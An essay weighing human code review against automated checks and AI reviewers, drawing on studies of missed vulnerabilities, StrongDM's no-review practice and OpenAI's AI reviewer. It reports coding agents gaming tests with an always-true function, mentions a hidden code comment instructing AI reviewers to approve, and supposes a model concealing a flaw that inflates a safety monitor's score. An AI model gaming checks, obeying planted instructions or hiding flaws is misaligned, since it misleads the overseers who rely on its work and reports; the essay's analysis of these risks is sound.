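In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested whether 146 people, most of them software developers, would notice a security flaw when reviewing code. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets text typed by a user run as part of a database command. The other 66 got a version that let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, so that the company would pay them. Both versions also had an ordinary bug in how they handled an unusual case.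 Anyone who missed the security flaw then got a warning that there was one and could look again.

| Fault | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 |

Reviewers said they recognised SQL injection because it is a textbook example. The negative number is more like the faults in the invoice service. If each reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of *k* reviewers working separately does so is

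1 − 0.79ᵏ

Two reviewers would find the fault 38% of the time, and it would take 13 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A property-based test would probably find it within a few tries, because about half of randomly chosen integers are negative. But someone would first have to state the rule that a purchase can't have a negative cost. That takes much the same insight as spotting the fault, but the firm needs the insight only once, because the test applies the rule to every later version.

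People also miss flaws they are looking for. When researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

In both experiments the code was unfamiliar, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pay more attention to their own projects. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) looked at review in real projects. It analysed 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects, identified 413 vulnerable changes, and concluded that review can catch common types of vulnerability. We can't tell from this study how many others the reviewers missed. Reviewers may miss vulnerabilities because they are looking for something else. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and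 most developers did not immediately mention security as something they focus on during review.

### How people review agents' code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. 44% said they would block an AI's change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19% for a person's.

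What developers do may differ from what they say. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers working with AI assistants. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security, but none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed unstated security problems without being prompted. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This is a concern for anyone relying on human review to check large changes from agents.

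In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, and 16% had a review involving a person. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part at similar rates, about 30% for the agents' pull requests and 31% for the people's.

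Those figures include some very light reviews. In these projects, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks". Some people may have read the code without commenting. Still, it is fairer to compare machine-run checks with this sort of review than with an expert reading every line.

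### What else review is for

Finding faults is only one purpose of review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists three others: enforcing a consistent style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the software is changing. Research at Microsoft found that reviewers' comments are mostly about style, small improvements and what the code's author intended, with relatively few about serious bugs.

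Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it, so the team gained much of its shared knowledge of how the software fitted together as a side effect of keeping up with reviews. With agents, reading code takes longer than writing it.

Review also settles who is responsible for a change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause an AI-written pull request, about twice the share for human-written ones. A reviewer who finds a strange line in a colleague's code can ask why it is there, but if an agent wrote the line, the person who submitted it may not know.

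### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all these purposes more cheaply, and that having agents write code while people review it is the worst arrangement, because people can't keep up and so approve code that looks right and passes the tests. Their review slows the firm down and provides little assurance. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable.

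There is fairly good evidence for the complaint that people approve agents' code superficially, but less for the claim that agents can serve every purpose of code review. For defect detection, Monperrus relies partly on benchmarks where agents fix known bugs, which tests a different skill from noticing a missing requirement.

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has tried working without human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team of three that started in July 2025 and adopted the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". AI agents write the code, and at first they cheated, for example by writing a function that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test.

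The team then replaced most of its reliance on tests with scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the code, so they work much like held-out tests. Simulated users carry out the scenarios, and an AI model judges the results:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

StrongDM's products connect to services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, a messaging program. Testing against the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so agents built working imitations of six of them. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that nobody would want in a live system.

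Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports that the agents built each imitation from the real service's public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with popular software libraries written for that service. Aiming for compatibility is a sensible precaution, because an agent that misread Okta's documentation could make the same mistake in both the product and the imitation, and the two would still work together. A library that other people wrote for the real Okta might expose the mistake.

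The satisfaction score can hide a serious flaw in security software. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a user trying to open somebody else's records, and the software always lets them. If everything else works, satisfaction is 99.9%. The firm would need to require a perfect score on the access scenarios separately. The AI judging the software may also have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it, as Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out.

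The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, describes a more gradual plan for moving in the same direction. In its later stages, people stop reviewing code and instead improve the specifications and background information that the agent works from. When something goes wrong, they ask what the model didn't know. Cherny places Anthropic at the third stage and moving towards the fourth, which Cherny has personally reached. Automated review and sandboxing (running code where it can't affect other systems) remain in place throughout, and Cherny warns teams to make sure they can trust each stage before moving to the next. Anthropic's advice to customers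 in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* is somewhat more cautious, recommending that they rebuild the development process around agents while keeping people involved.

### Missing outcome data

McCarthy gives no figures for defects, security incidents or customer complaints, and Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, describes working demonstrations rather than results from customers. Cherny's stages are a plan, with no published comparison of faults before and after. So there is no good evidence yet on whether software built this way is more or less reliable than software reviewed by people.

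The closest data come from a study of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Osmani reports that the study compared periods of low and high AI use and found that merges without any review rose by 31% and incidents per pull request more than tripled. But the amount of code and the speed of work also rose, so we can't tell how much of the increase in incidents came from missing reviews. These teams stopped reviewing some changes mostly because they fell behind, whereas StrongDM stopped on purpose and built a replacement for review.

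A large firm could get better evidence by choosing at random which routine pull requests a person reviews, then counting the faults that later appear in each group. If 2% of unreviewed pull requests caused a fault and review halved that, the firm would need about 2,300 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many companies could do this in a few months.

### The case for human understanding

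The main argument against replacing human review is that checking whether a program does what somebody wanted usually requires judgement. The task can seem mechanical in programming contests, where each puzzle comes with an automatic checker, but on a real project nobody writes down every requirement in advance. Developers discover complications as they work and decide how to handle them. An agent doing the same work makes those decisions too, and people who see only the specification and the test results may never learn what it decided.

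When failures are visible and do little harm, a team can fix them and add scenarios to keep them from happening again, as supporters of automation argue. A customer who gets a wrong bill will probably complain, but Birch won't complain that Alder has been reading its invoices, because Birch doesn't know. A team that keeps adjusting a program until every score looks good will remove the errors that affect the scores and may leave the others in place.

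Ordinary review often doesn't provide the understanding that this argument for human review depends on. In the LeadDev survey described earlier, most respondents said they grasp the intent of a change but not every detail. The argument therefore does little to defend the current practice of glancing at everything, and better supports reading a small amount of important code very carefully.

GitHub's auditor says fuzzing also needs supervision. Somebody has to check the coverage reports for code the fuzzer hasn't reached and write harnesses for it. They also have to inspect timeouts, since most are false alarms but a few reveal real performance faults. The auditor admitted that this much expert attention doesn't scale to over 1,300 projects, and hoped that agents would soon help.

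AI agents now do much of the routine maintenance of fuzzing, as the $720 audit of OSS-Fuzz harnesses suggests, so the objection that fuzzing depends on people is weaker there than it was. The objection still applies to deciding what to test, although an agent could have compared the libraries in Ubuntu's document viewer with those in the fuzzing build and noticed that DjVuLibre was missing.

A similar problem affects Monperrus's plan to involve people when an agent reports that it is unsure. An agent that rounds the tax on every line has no particular reason to be unsure, because many firms do that. Monperrus's other trigger, a fixed risk threshold, is safer. The firm can require a person's approval for any change to the files that handle logins or payments, and a few lines of ordinary code can enforce this without relying on an agent's judgment.

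### AI reviewers as a third option

An AI reviewer reads code as a person would, but fast enough to keep up with coding agents. Unlike a fuzzer, it can compare a change with the request behind it and with the rest of the program. In the invoice service, it might notice that this page, unlike other pages, doesn't check who owns a record.

Trębacz reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's internal reviewer were positive, and that the reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with the change alone. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Both figures are good signs that the comments are useful, but neither measures how many faults the reviewer missed.

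OpenAI deliberately has it leave some problems out. In the talk, Trębacz explains that a comment should be worth more than it costs. If *p* is the chance that the comment is right, this means

*p* × *B* > *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *B* is the cost of the bug it would prevent, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the harm done if someone acts on a false one. Suppose checking takes an hour of a $50-an-hour engineer's time and a false comment does no further harm. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is then worth making only if the bug would cost more than $100.

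Reporting only the more likely problems makes sense when a person is also reading the code. If nobody else will read it, the firm should want reports of less likely problems too, especially in code that controls access, where *B* is very large. Trębacz says the reviewer can be adjusted this way, and that different parts of a codebase need different levels of scrutiny.

The reviewer also has to guess what the developer intended, which is sometimes hard. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some of the bugs broke rules from a particular field, such as how an insurer divides a premium over part of a year. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how visible the bug was from the code alone. Reviewers could detect a flat tax rate where the law uses bands, because the arithmetic looked wrong.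 The invoice service's rounding would probably be harder to detect, because it looks normal. Each experiment used only five functions, so these rates are very rough.

People may also trust AI reviewers too much. Trębacz has seen developers start to treat an AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested 29 professional developers and found that those who started from an automated review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, so they might have overlooked problems in others. They didn't save time, because they had to check the comments. Models have improved a lot since then, but better comments could make people even less likely to check the rest of the code.

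A more serious concern, raised earlier, is that the same model writes and reviews OpenAI's code. Monperrus suggests requiring several different models to agree, which would help with ordinary blind spots. An attacker could also hide an instruction in the code, such as a comment telling any AI reviewer to approve it, and Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this.

Running the code gives some protection against both, since people can reproduce a reported failure and comments in the code don't affect a fuzzer. But this doesn't help when the reviewer fails to report a fault that no automated check covers.

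OpenAI seems to use both AI and human review for its most exposed code. According to Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, OpenAI also has people review code that it ships to devices or the web.

### Review function by function

The entries below are judgements based on this evidence, and they assume that the firm keeps its checks working.

| Purpose of review | Checks that run the code | AI reviewer | What people still do |
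|---|---|---|---|
| Finding crashes and memory errors | Can take over where harnesses reach | Can support | Decide what to test |
| Finding wrong results | Can take over once there is a rule | Can suggest rules | Approve the rules |
| Finding missing access checks | Can take over once there is a rule | Can spot common cases | Decide who may see what |
| Enforcing style | Cannot | Can take over | Choose the style |
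| Judging whether the change is what the user wanted | Can support | Can support | Make the final decision |
| Judging the design | Can support, by measuring speed and memory use | Can support | Decide on lasting changes |
| Spreading understanding | Can support | Can support | Read, ask and discuss |
| Taking responsibility | Cannot | Cannot | All of it |

In the second and third rows, people can do their part without reading any code. The accountant can't review a tax function, but can easily check a list of 20 invoices with their totals. This might be better oversight than a programmer's review, because the accountant knows the right answers. A working demonstration can similarly help establish what the user wanted.

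Design is harder to check by example. Two versions of the invoice service may behave identically, but one may be much harder to change later. Monperrus argues that reviewing individual changes was never a good way to protect a design, and that teams should use design documents and separate discussions instead. That seems right, as long as somebody checks whether the agents' code follows the design. An AI reviewer with access to the whole codebase could do much of this checking.

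Monperrus also expects agents to spread knowledge by explaining each change, perhaps better than a busy colleague would. An explanation only helps if people read it, and an agent that misunderstood the task may explain its code wrongly. The firm could check whether its developers understand the software by having them predict what it will do with ten unusual orders, then running the orders. If most predictions are wrong, the developers don't understand the software well enough, even if it passes every test.

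An automated check cannot be held responsible for a failure. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if unreviewed security software failed: the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model, or the company that sold the product. Existing law generally assumes that a person has reviewed the work, and software contracts still contain the disclaimers they had when people wrote and reviewed every line.

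A person doesn't necessarily have to read all the code to be responsible for it. A firm could name someone who answers for the rules, the tests and the decision to release. That person would need the authority to stop a release and enough knowledge of the checks to judge when they are too weak.

### A file parser, a billing service and safety research

Osmani suggests deciding how much to review code based on what happens if it fails, how long it will last and how many people need to understand it. The decision depends just as much on which oracles are available.

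A file parser such as the logo decoder is the best candidate for dropping routine human review. Its worst faults are memory errors, for which sanitizers already provide an oracle. The firm can check the decoded pictures against another decoder's output. Human review also has a poor record here, since both people and fuzzers missed the FFmpeg bug for years. The firm should have an AI reviewer look for faults that need very large files or unlikely numbers, and have a person periodically confirm that the harnesses still reach most of the code. If the parser handles files from strangers on millions of computers, an occasional expert audit is also worth the money.

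For the billing service, people should review the rules rather than most of the code. The accountant supplies the rounding rule and some held-out invoices, and someone who knows the customers decides who may see which records. Tests can then check every version against these rules, using generated orders and two customer accounts. A programmer should still read changes to the code for logins, access and payments, because a missing rule there could expose every customer without anyone noticing. That code is a small part of the program, so the amount to read needn't grow as fast as the rest of the code.

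Safety research code has the weakest oracles, because researchers run experiments to find out results they don't already know. Suppose a team tests how well a monitoring system detects deceptive answers from an AI model, and the system detects 60 out of 100. For 30 of the 40 it misses, its reply is in an unexpected format, and the agent's scoring script silently discards those cases. The script reports a detection rate of 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%.

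The error causes no crash, and 86% is a believable result. It is also a welcome one, which makes the error more dangerous, because researchers tend to investigate disappointing results and accept good ones. In a billing service, complaints might later expose a mistake. Here, a company might release an unsafe model because of the wrong figure, and by then it could be too late to correct the mistake.

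Machine-run checks can still help a good deal. Checking that the number of scored answers equals the number supplied would catch this fault. The team can also test the script on made-up data with a known score, or have a different model write a second script and compare the results. For theoretical work, a computer-checked proof may be enough. But someone has to decide whether the score measures what the team wanted to know, which requires understanding how the code selects the data and calculates the result.

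The code that computes the score may be only a few hundred lines, even in a large project, so a researcher can read it closely. This matters most when the model that wrote the code is also the one being tested, because it could have a reason to hide a flaw, and a fuzzer won't detect a flaw that changes only the score.
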